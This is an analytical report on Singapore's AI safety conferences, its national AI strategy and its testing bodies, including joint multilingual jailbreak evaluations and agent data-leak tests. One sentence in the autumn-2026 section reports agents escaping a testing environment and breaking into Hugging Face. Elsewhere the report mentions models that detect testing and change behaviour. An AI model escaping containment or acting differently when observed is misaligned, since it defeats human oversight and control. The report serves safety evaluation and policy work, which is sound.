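# Why Singapore's Government Convened the Singapore Conference on AI

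## The conference and the government bodies that run it

The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) is a series of meetings where Singapore's government brings together researchers, company staff and officials from many countries to discuss artificial intelligence. The first, in December 2023, covered AI and its uses in general. The second, in April 2025, dealt only with AI safety, meaning research on how to keep AI systems reliable, secure and under human control. Its theme was "International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety" (ISE), and a third meeting took place under that name in May 2026. The main product of the series is the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical safety research that participants drew up in 2025 and revised in 2026.

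Much of that research concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Singapore builds none, though its public institutes do train language models. The Government of Singapore's May 2026 update of the national AI strategy describes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages that frontier developers have served poorly. But nobody in the government presents these as rivals to the leading systems, and Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of digital policy, conceded in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025) that the country may not originate the most sophisticated models. Ministers and outsiders have offered different explanations for why the government would host scientists to discuss the safety of systems that companies elsewhere design, train and sell. It helps to know first who called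 each meeting, who came, and what the hosts asked them to produce.

### The ministry and its agency

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) is responsible for AI policy. Until July 2024 it was called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI). In *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), the ministry said its remit included information technology, cyber security, the media, the national library and the government's public communication. MCI also administered the Smart Nation Group, which was formally part of the Prime Minister's Office. The group drives the digitalisation of public services and leads the country's "Smart Nation" strategies. In a written answer to parliament, MDDI (2024) explained that the government had merged the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group with MCI's digital development functions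 in October 2023, and that the ministry's new name reflected its wider role. The first conference opened about two months after the merger.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is a statutory board, an agency that has its own legal identity and staff but answers to a ministry. Roughly, IMDA carries out the digital policy that MDDI sets, and it also regulates the sector. The ministry and the Smart Nation Group ran the 2023 conference, and IMDA ran the next two.

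### Twelve questions in December 2023

MCI and the Smart Nation Group organised the first conference with the Topos Institute, a research institute whose work includes scientific modelling software. The conference ran from 4 to 6 December 2023 with the theme "For the Global Good". The ministry had announced "over 40" experts in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023), and 42 attended, from 16 countries according to *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference* (2023). The opening dinner had more than 100 guests and was also the launch of Singapore's second National AI Strategy (NAIS 2.0).

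*SCAI* (2024), by the Topos Institute, describes a conference made up entirely of discussion and directed jointly by two people from the institute and two officials: He Ruimin, the government's Chief AI Officer, and Wanyi Weng, director of the National AI Office. Delegates started with 170 candidate questions about AI and narrowed them to 12 through debate and indicative votes. They also had to write a report within the same three days, and produced one of 74 pages. For each question, they set out the context and assumptions, worded the question exactly, explained which other problems a good answer would unlock, and then listed signs of progress.

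Most of these twelve questions, known as the SCAI Questions, concern topics other than safety in the narrow sense, such as sharing data across borders, using AI in education and science, securing fair competition and slowing disinformation. Three are directly about safety. The first is "How do we ensure that AI models and systems are reliable and trustworthy?" The second is about establishing and upholding methods for AI safety evaluation, and the third covers both catastrophic risks and existing harms, with a note that opinions differ on their severity, probability and urgency. The question of how to elicit the values that AI systems should follow brings the total to four. In 2025 Teo said that many of the questions had revolved around governance and safety. That is fair if governance is counted, since the questions on regulation and disinformation bring the number to about half, but it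 makes the first conference sound more like the second than it was.

Participants came to the conference from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, MIT, Stanford, Oxford, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of AI, as well as the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, which works on development economics. Four participants, including He Ruimin, sat on the United Nations advisory body on AI, which held its first in-person meeting in New York later that week. According to the Topos Institute, they used the new report to inform the discussion there.

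### April 2025 and the Singapore Consensus

The second meeting was held on 26 April 2025. IMDA organised it with support from MDDI, according to the conference's website (*SCAI 2025*). It took place around the same time as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, which brought some 8,500 participants to Singapore. That presumably made it easier to attract specialists. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, over twice as many people as in 2023 but from fewer countries.

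An Expert Planning Committee of eight academics shaped the programme. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, list them as:

- Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj, of the Quebec institute Mila
- Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, of the University of California, Berkeley
- Max Tegmark, of MIT
- Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, of Tsinghua University in Beijing
- Luke Ong, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore

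The delegates started without a draft in 2023, but for the 2025 conference the committee wrote a consultation draft beforehand. Organisers sent it to all participants, who commented in several rounds, both in writing and in speech. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs and that 33 governments backed, and on existing research agendas from bodies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute. The conference website presents the discussions as also building on the SCAI Questions, but the document's account of its sources does not mention them, so the link to 2023 looks weaker than the website suggests. There was more continuity in the staff. He Ruimin is among the 2025 contributors, now listed under MDDI, and two IMDA officials, Lee Wan Sie and Vanessa Wilfred, were among the five people who coordinated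 the writing.

The Consensus sorts technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes better tests and benchmarks, more precise and repeatable measurement, and secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without anyone stealing it. Development covers the work before release, which is specifying how a system should behave, building it to that specification and verifying that it complies. Control covers the work after release, which includes monitoring a system in use, intervening when it misbehaves, watching the wider population of AI systems, and preparing society for the effects. The Consensus covers only general-purpose AI, leaves out research on AI policy, and stresses that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. It bases its argument for cooperation between rivals on what it calls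 areas of mutual interest, and its first example is thresholds for unacceptable risk. It argues that some safety knowledge gives its owner little competitive advantage while an accident anywhere damages everyone, so companies and states can share that knowledge, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety.

The first ISE took place on 26 April 2025, according to the Consensus, the conference website and the heading of the minister's speech. The Singapore AISI, the national AI safety institute, gives the same date in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). IMDA's event page for the following year, *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, mistakenly gives May 2025. The error may come from the AISI's notice of the document, which is dated 8 May.

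### May 2026

For the third meeting, the organisers dropped the SCAI name and kept only ISE. The ministry had announced the meeting in February at the India AI Impact Summit, and said in *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the meeting would look closely at AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight. IMDA gives the dates as 17 to 19 May 2026, at a hotel on the resort island of Sentosa. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 to 19 May. Both could be correct if the 17th was a preliminary day, and the billing of Teo's speech on the 18th as part of the "Main Conference" suggests it was.

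IMDA again organised the event, this time with three outside supporters: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI; the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers; and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. More than 100 people attended. The government's strategy update puts the number of countries at 12, while Bengio and colleagues put it at 13, as does Roy Choudhury (2026) in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, a news report from the week of the meeting. Thirteen is the better figure, because the revised Consensus dates from July and lists its contributors by name, whereas the strategy update came out on 20 May, the day after the meeting closed, and may well be based on an earlier list.

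All eight members of the 2025 planning committee sat on the new 14-member steering committee in 2026. The six additions included Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A government official now helped to steer the document as well as write it, though as one of 14 members. The 2025 contributors included people from Chinese universities and research institutes, but none from the country's large technology companies. The 2026 list has people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

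The revised Consensus adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, networks and other public systems for failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. In 2025 this was a subsection of the area on control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because incidents had multiplied over the year, especially those involving cyber attacks and sexual imagery. They also single out models whose weights anyone can download, which they place 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and models that can tell when someone is testing them and may then behave differently. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure a person can interrupt it. This kind of report was new for the series because it covers what companies can do now and draws on leading developers'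 accounts of their own practices. The main report also has a new note that sorts the research by policy area, from child safety to biological weapons, for people who fund research or set standards.

### What the hosts asked for

Over thirty months, the government greatly narrowed what it asked of its guests. In 2023 it asked them which questions about AI were important. In 2025 it asked which technical safety problems researchers should work on first, and in 2026 it asked them to revise those priorities and describe good practice with agents. It did not ask them at any meeting to negotiate rules or judge Singapore's own. In 2025 the minister expressed hope that participants would discuss how to turn safety research into policy, but the Consensus excludes policy research. IMDA officials have since filled some of that gap. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's AI policy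 site, they recommend the Consensus to governments as a research roadmap and as a common language for the states of Southeast Asia.

The move from ministry to agency is harder to interpret. It could mean that safety had become operational work, like IMDA's writing of testing guidance and dealings with companies, which would fit the narrower theme. Interest higher up in government seems to have continued. Teo opened the 2023 and 2025 meetings and gave the opening speech at the main conference in 2026. In August 2025, *About SCAI*, on the conference website, still described the series as a flagship MDDI event supporting the national AI strategy.

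The conference documents are a poor guide to the government's views because they were written not to represent them. *The SCAI Questions* (2023) states in its foreword that it does not necessarily represent the views of the organisers, and the contributors to the 2025 Consensus took part in their individual capacities. The invitations are better evidence, since they show that someone in the Singapore government wanted American and Chinese scientists to meet, together with the leading companies, and produce a list of research problems. But the government would have drawn up much the same guest list whether it feared an AI accident on its own territory, hoped to impress investors, or wanted a larger part in diplomacy than its size would normally allow.

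## What the national AI strategy says about safety

NAIS 2.0, which the government launched at the 2023 conference, is better evidence of the government's intentions than the conference documents, because it sets out what the government wanted from AI and names the conference as one way to achieve it.

### The first strategy

The government published its first national AI strategy in 2019. That year it also issued the Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies on using AI in ways that are explainable, fair and centred on people.

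Smart Nation's 2019 *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is mainly about deployment. Singapore aimed to lead by 2030 in developing and deploying AI in sectors that matter to its citizens and businesses, starting with five projects: freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, personalised education and border clearance. The government also listed five "enablers", or conditions for AI to spread, including a "Progressive and Trusted Environment" and international collaboration. It wanted people to trust AI so that companies could test, develop and deploy it in Singapore, and it wanted foreign partners partly to shape the international discussion. The risks it considered included breaches of privacy, cyber attacks, disruption to jobs, and institutions shedding responsibility as machines made more of their decisions. So four years before the first conference, the government already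 saw trust and foreign partners as part of Singapore's appeal as a place to use AI, for reasons that had little to do with frontier models.

### Fifteen actions

NAIS 2.0 includes both ideas in a larger plan. *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, sets two goals. "Excellence" means developing strength in a few areas of AI, and "empowerment" means helping people and businesses to use AI with confidence. The strategy divides the work into three "systems": the companies, public bodies and researchers that drive AI activity; people and communities; and infrastructure and environment. The systems contain ten enablers, which are divided into fifteen actions for the next three to five years. Smart Nation's *Harnessing AI for the public good* lists all fifteen on one page, which makes them easy to sort by subject.

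| Subject | Actions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Industry: company AI centres, start-ups, adoption by businesses | 1, 2, 7 | 3 |
| Talent: recruiting top researchers, training specialists and workers, a site where they can meet | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 4 |
| Computing power | 10 | 1 |
| Public services, research plans and data | 3, 4, 11, 12 | 4 |
| Safety: regulation and security | 13, 14 | 2 |
| Foreign partners | 15 | 1 |

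By a rough count, eight of the fifteen actions concern industry, talent and computing power, and three concern safety or foreign partners. That last figure could be as high as five, because the research plans in Action 4 include some work on safety and Action 11 supports technologies that protect privacy, or lower than three, because Action 15 is about innovation as well as governance. On any count, NAIS 2.0 is mostly a plan for economic growth and better public services. The government puts Actions 13 to 15 in the same system as computing power and data, and describes that system as a requirement for successful "AI value creation".

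### Where safety comes in

Safety first appears in the plans for research. The government chose three themes for basic AI research: Reasoning AI, Resource-Efficient AI and Responsible AI. Lawrence Wong, then Deputy Prime Minister and now Prime Minister, described the third as work on AI that is trustworthy and safe, less biased, more reliable and open to audit. He said the government chose these three because Singapore could develop a competitive advantage in them.

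Most of the strategy's other discussion of safety is under the enabler called "Trusted Environment". There the government describes risks ranging from poor model quality to loss of control and existential risk. It calls the last two "fears" and commits only to hearing all perspectives. Its immediate concerns are biased or wrong outputs, weak defences against attack, and misuse for scams, cyber attacks and disinformation. The government therefore knew in December 2023 about the worries that would dominate the 2025 conference, but had not adopted them.

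In Action 13, the government promised regulation that favours innovation but still has guardrails. It would revise the Model AI Governance Framework and AI Verify, its testing toolkit, and clarify who in the supply chain is responsible for what. Safeguards would depend on the use, so software for improving a video game would face lighter demands than software that helps managers choose whom to hire. The government would also work with partners on research into alignment (getting AI systems to follow human intentions and values) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). This research commitment comes closest to the later Singapore Consensus. The government also planned to nurture domestic testing, inspection and certification firms, so it saw safety as a possible industry as well as a duty. Action 14 covers security, starting with advice to companies and users and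 moving on to technical standards and joint "red teams", groups that attack an AI system to find its weaknesses.

The conference appears under Action 15, in the enabler called "Leader in Thought and Action". The government describes AI as a field of contest between great powers, argues that its effects cross borders, and wants the discussion to include countries that do not build the most advanced models. It says that being a serious international partner is important for keeping Singapore's position as a trusted hub. One method it lists is to "actively profile Singapore's approaches to AI" through events such as the Singapore Conference on AI. The surrounding text is about sharing experience with other countries, especially the 108 members of the Forum of Small States, which Singapore convenes. AGORA's copy of the strategy thus presents the conference fairly directly as a way to build Singapore's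 reputation and partnerships. The strategy predates the series' turn to safety research, so it explains why the conference was founded better than why its subject changed in 2025.

### Wong's case against strict licensing

Wong (2023) explained the reasoning behind the strategy in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*. He said that governments had largely left social media alone, and that this had led to cyber-bullying, harm to young people's mental health and misinformation. He expected AI to raise even deeper problems, but thought governments should resist the temptation to impose strict rules at once, because AI is so general that nobody can predict its best uses, and regulators could not keep up. Licensing AI systems only on proof that they would cause no harm would very likely stop all innovation. Singapore would therefore look for a "pragmatic balance", with sandboxes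 (controlled settings where companies can experiment), guard rails against systemic risks, and rules that it would revise as the technology changed.

Wong then said that rules for AI should ideally be global, because the failure of a single model could have effects everywhere. But states increasingly treat AI as a contest that one of them will win, which makes agreement hard. Wong accepted this and concluded that like-minded countries should work together to shape global governance, with Singapore doing its part. He hoped that Singapore's efforts would attract partners and earn it a place among the pace-setters in AI.

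The domestic half of Wong's argument works only against an extreme form of licensing, in which a company must prove that a general-purpose system will never do harm. Nobody can prove that, so such a licence would amount to a ban. Regulators of medicines and aircraft instead require evidence that the risks are acceptable. A government could also require companies to report serious incidents, to test AI before using it in a hospital, or to have a person review an automated decision about someone's job. Wong did not argue against any of these measures, and NAIS 2.0 expressly allows for a range of measures from regulation to voluntary guidelines.

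Singapore has used that middle ground. In a written answer to parliament in July 2026, MDDI (2026) cited a law against the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content showing candidates during elections. The law is binding, addresses one known harm, and does not require anyone to prove in advance that a system is safe.

Wong's point about uncertainty is stronger. Officials who cannot foresee how people will use AI are likely to write bad rules about its uses, and voluntary guidance is an easy way to learn which safeguards work. MDDI also argues that guidelines for particular sectors, which may not be compulsory at first, give regulators feedback for later policy. Uncertainty is a weaker reason to avoid mandatory testing or accident reporting, which would provide the missing information. The social media example also weakens the case for waiting, because governments waited then too,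 and Singapore's approach will differ only if it stops waiting in time. Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what would turn the government's voluntary guidance on AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its written answer of 6 May 2026, MDDI (2026) named no trigger, and said it would monitor how each sector used agents and adjust the guidance as necessary.

Singapore has another reason to avoid heavy licensing, which Wong only touched on when he said that every leading city wants to be an AI hub. Companies that disliked Singapore's rules could easily work elsewhere, and its market is too small to make many of them stay. I think this very likely played a part.

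Wong's international remedy, a gathering of like-minded countries, would also fall short if rivalry between states is the obstacle, because the rivals need to talk to each other. The later conferences fit the problem better, since they brought in scientists and companies from both the United States and China.

### The update of May 2026

The government revised the strategy on 20 May 2026 without changing its vision. By then it had set up a National AI Council, which Wong has chaired since February. In her foreword to the update, Josephine Teo gives the council three tasks, none of which is safety: to build AI capabilities, speed up adoption across the economy and make Singapore a leading hub for innovation. *Singapore launches national AI programs, new council to drive sector-wide deployment* (Galvez, 2026) likewise describes a strategy that puts rapid, responsible adoption ahead of building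 frontier-scale models. The council's main programmes, which the government calls national AI Missions, cover manufacturing, finance, transport links and healthcare, sectors that produced around 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025.

The update also covers a national research plan, which Teo had launched in January, with over S$1 billion for public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030. The government does not say how much of this will go to safety, and the money also pays for applied research, engineers and scholarships. Responsible AI remains a priority for the new research centres, along with resource-efficient AI and newer fields such as agents and robotics.

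The ministry's factsheet from the same day, *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (MDDI, 2026), groups the revised priorities into three areas: transforming sectors and public services, spreading adoption, and building an AI hub. The ministry places governance and public assurance under adoption, and convening foreign partners under the hub. It cautions that the grouping is illustrative and that many priorities serve more than one area. Still, it does not present safety as an aim in its own right.

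The wording on foreign partners has changed more. In 2023 Wong spoke of like-minded countries. In 2026 the government wanted Singapore to be a hub where partners can meet "across divides", and argued that such hubs had become more valuable as the European Union regulated, the United States deregulated and competition intensified. Smart Nation's official web page, *National AI Strategy*, still describes like-minded partners as pathfinders for wider cooperation.

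Meanwhile, the government has expanded its voluntary guidance, adding a framework for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. It describes the agent framework as the first from any government. Under that framework, companies should not let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. They should also tell users when they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and what data it can access. The financial regulator has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk, and the health ministry has revised its guidelines for AI in healthcare.

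### Legislation by late 2026

In the update, the government promised to assess the need for "horizontal AI legislation", a general law covering every sector. It said it would not hesitate to legislate where necessary and effective, but had found it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first. Alex Yeo, another member of parliament, asked which risks would justify regulation, and whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions in areas such as employment. In its July answer, MDDI set no risk threshold for regulation and announced no oversight requirement. It pointed to existing laws that require employers who use AI to treat workers fairly and allow the police to disrupt AI-enabled scams, and said it would continue to study the question.

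Ministers sounded more worried in the autumn. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software, and other leading developers had reported incidents too. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) reports Teo's view that the developers' safeguards against misuse are important but insufficient. In September she had compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep people safe. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports her argument that aviation would never have grown without such assurances and that AI would need something similar in time. Her example is a useful corrective to Wong's because it shows an industry that grew with the help of binding rules.

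The government made its most far-reaching safety proposals internationally. On 26 September Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told the United Nations that states should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty like the one on climate change. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he named loss of control over autonomous systems as one of three main risks. That week Singapore also joined some 20 other countries and the European Union in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models. A month later Wong proposed that interested countries start a pilot scheme to share information on serious AI incidents and near misses. *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports his observation that what is currently known about the safety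 of frontier models comes from their developers.

At home, the government limited itself to study and guidance. In early October, Teo said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). On 4 November, a member of parliament proposed a registry for checking the identity and authority of AI agents. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, replied that the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess whether a national registry might eventually be needed. Nearly six months after the update, ministers had neither announced a general AI law nor ruled one out.

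Binding rules for frontier developers and voluntary guidance for local companies are compatible if one accepts Wong's view that governance should ideally be global. The combination also suits Singapore, since the binding rules would fall mainly on foreign companies. The autumn statements came after all three conferences, so they cannot explain why the government began the series, but they are some evidence that its interest in safety goes beyond promotion.

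In the national AI strategy, ministers declared growth their first priority and safety one of the conditions for it. The strategy doesn't show whether they acted on those priorities, and the progress reported in the 2026 update is the government's own account. A promise to support research on alignment and evaluations is not evidence that anyone has hired the researchers or paid for the tests.

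## The testing bodies that Singapore built

The government was already paying for AI testing when it wrote NAIS 2.0, which is evidence of its commitment to testing specifically. In 2022 it released a testing toolkit and funded a research centre. In 2023 it set up a foundation to develop the toolkit, and in 2024 it made the research centre its AI safety institute.

### AI Verify

IMDA launched AI Verify in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. Ten companies had tried an early version, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). The agency then opened an international pilot of the toolkit, which drew interest from more than 50 companies, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS. The number that finished a test may have been much smaller.

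Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, a copy of IMDA's 2023 press release and fact sheet, explains how the toolkit works. Suppose a bank wants to test a model that scores loan applications. It installs the software on its own systems, so it doesn't have to send the model or its customers' data to anyone. It then runs technical tests on three of the framework's principles, which are fairness (whether the model treats some groups of applicants worse), explainability (which facts about an applicant drive the score) and robustness (whether the model still works when the data are noisy). Next, staff complete process checks, recording how the bank built and manages the system. These cover all 11 principles, including security, accountability and human oversight. The software then produces a report, which the bank can share with anyone it chooses.

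Safety is one of the 11 principles but not one of the three with technical tests. A report can therefore show that a company has safety procedures without measuring how safely its system behaves. IMDA also cautioned that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and cannot guarantee that a system is free from risk or bias. The bank in the example decides how large a gap between groups of applicants is tolerable. The first version worked only on models that classify or predict from tables and images, so it could not test a chatbot.

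IMDA extended the framework to generative AI in 2025. It also worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on "crosswalks", documents that match items in AI Verify to items in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide. The first came out in 2023 and the second, for generative AI, in 2025. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Teo's reason for the crosswalks was to make it easier for companies working in both countries to meet their obligations. They benefit trade more than safety, because they spare these companies some duplicated paperwork.

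### The foundation and its members

IMDA launched the AI Verify Foundation on 7 June 2023. Seven "premier members" set its strategic direction and the plan for developing the toolkit: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company set up by Singapore's state investor Temasek. Five of the seven are American technology companies, and IBM owns Red Hat. More than 50 general members joined at the start, including Meta, the Chinese company SenseTime and Singapore Airlines. By May 2026 the Foundation had more than 250 corporate members, according to the Government of Singapore.

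The Foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA, as Roy Choudhury notes. Its executive director is Lee Wan Sie, the IMDA official who worked on both versions of the Singapore Consensus.

The Foundation's first tool for large language models was Project Moonshot, which is open source. It combines red teaming with benchmarking, in which testers give a model a fixed set of prompts and score the answers. In February 2025 the Foundation and IMDA began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which companies that had deployed generative AI let specialist firms test it. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) describes 16 testers working with 17 deployers in ten industries. The pilot then became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

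By May 2026 the Sandbox had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. That total probably includes the pilot, since its 17 deployers and the 13 cases in AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) add up to exactly 30. If so, the Sandbox added about one application a month in its first year. The latest cases are quite varied:

- Changi General Hospital had a chatbot tested that junior doctors use to look up guidelines on diagnosis and doses.
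- The Singapore Academy of Law did the same with a tool that finds cases and legislation.
- The Thai firm KBTG wanted to know how its internal chatbot coped with staff who mix Thai and English.
- MangaChat submitted a chatbot that gives children early emotional support.

In all of these, the tester examines a finished product in the setting where people will use it. This matters because a model that is safe in general can still recommend the wrong dose to a junior doctor if it is badly connected to the hospital's guidelines.

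### Accrediting the testers

Companies that want an outside test have few competent testers to choose from. Teo announced an accreditation scheme for testers at the ISE in May 2026, and on 14 October IMDA named the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All but PwC had tested applications in the Sandbox's latest round.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out how the Foundation accredits firms that test AI systems. The Foundation checks a firm's technical skill against IMDA's testing guidelines, and also checks its track record, finances and capacity. It charges no fees, and accreditation lasts 12 months. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, explained in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) that each firm is recognised only for particular kinds of testing. Accreditation does not certify the systems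 that a firm tests. A test covers an agreed list of risks on a given date, and the company that bought the system remains responsible for everything else, including later updates.

One criterion for accreditation is "a commitment of business activity in Singapore", and the Foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to customers. Neither is needed to ensure the quality of tests, so the government evidently also wants a domestic testing industry, as NAIS 2.0 had said. It has taken its testing methods abroad too. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard for benchmarking and red teaming that builds on AI Verify and the Sandbox. If other countries adopt it, firms that learned to do this testing in Singapore will have an early advantage.

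IMDA has recently turned to AI agents. On the day it named the five firms, it published a starter kit for testing agents in four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. Testers are meant to check the steps an agent took as well as its final result. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that IMDA consulted the Singapore AISI and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

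### A research centre becomes a safety institute

IMDA and the National Research Foundation originally funded the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) at Nanyang Technological University to work on "trust technologies", giving it S$50 million over five years from October 2022. These technologies included ways to analyse data without exposing personal details, and methods for verifying and explaining how AI systems perform. The centre was to fund university research, help companies turn it into products, run a sandbox for data sharing and train 100 specialists. Its *About Us* page still lists its objectives as helping industry digitalise and strengthening Singapore's position as a trusted hub.

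On 22 May 2024, IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) as Singapore's AI safety institute, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA sets the institute's policy and deals with foreign governments, while the DTC leads the technical work in partnership with IMDA.

The designation seems to have added little money. The only funding the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists in *About Us* is the 2022 grant, which was made more than a year and a half before the designation and also has to pay for privacy work. New money may have come through other channels, such as the national research plan. The institute gives no staff numbers in *About Us*, and it claims no power to demand access to a model, compel a test or delay a release.

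The centre clearly gained a role abroad. As the designated institute, it could join the international network of AI safety institutes, which several governments and the European Union formed in 2024 to develop common testing methods. Singapore soon signed agreements with two other members. Thian reports in *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* that the November 2024 agreement with the UK covers research, international standards, exchanges between the two institutes and testing frameworks. Two weeks later, Singapore's ministry signed an arrangement with the European Commission, whose AI Office oversees general-purpose models under EU law. The Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) lists information exchange, joint testing, shared tools and benchmarks, standards and research as areas of cooperation. The joint tests are a better guide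 to what the institute can do than the agreements, which are easy to sign.

### Two models in ten languages

The fullest example is an exercise that Singapore led with eight partners, including Japan, Kenya, the UK and the EU. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Developers do most of their safety training and testing in English, so the institutes wanted to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Malay or Kiswahili, and whether a language model could grade the responses.

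They chose two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download. From existing test sets they took 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated all or some of these into each of nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, and Japan and Australia repeated one language each to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then made the same two judgements, which overrode the model's when they differed.

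On average, 85.1% of answers were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, though every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

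The automatic judge's grades differed from the human graders' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. When asked how to find someone's address from their internet connection, one model warned that this might be illegal and then outlined some methods. Automatic grading alone would therefore have overstated how well the safeguards worked.

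The numbers are only indicative, because they come from a single run per language with few human graders. The finding about the judge is more useful, since testers widely use language models to grade other models.

Singapore's institute also led the work on data leaks and fraud in a 2025 joint exercise to test agents, while the UK led the work on cyber security, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Agents did much worse than chatbots had in an earlier exercise. The UK AI Security Institute puts the agents' pass rate at roughly 40% in English, but cautions that the two exercises used different models and topics.

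A later test with South Korea looked at agents that leak data without anyone attacking them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 office and customer-service tasks. In one, the agent had to send a business partner a summary of their last meeting, using notes that revealed its company was thinking of suing that partner. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times per model. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, task set and version. One model leaked nothing in 60 runs of Singapore's tasks but completed only 35 of those runs correctly, which is why Baek and colleagues score safety and competence separately.

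### How Singapore compares with the UK

The UK's institute began with far more money. In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, over three times the DTC's entire five-year grant, which also has to cover privacy and data sharing. These starting sums are a rough guide to what either institute spends on safety today, but the gap is wide enough that Singapore is very unlikely to have closed it with the 2022 grant.

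Singapore has nevertheless done much more in the joint tests than its budget would suggest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the part each of the network's ten members played in its three published exercises. Singapore could have had the title of a safety institute by only translating prompts, but it was among the leaders in all three exercises, and the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Canada and Kenya have no documented record of running a model in any of them.

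Adan and colleagues criticize this arrangement because the members that ran the tests also largely decided what counted as a failure. In the agent exercise, automatic grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the speakers best placed to notice the errors had little control over the tools. The criticism applies fairly strongly to Singapore because it presents itself as a partner of smaller and poorer countries.

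### Voluntary tests and company influence

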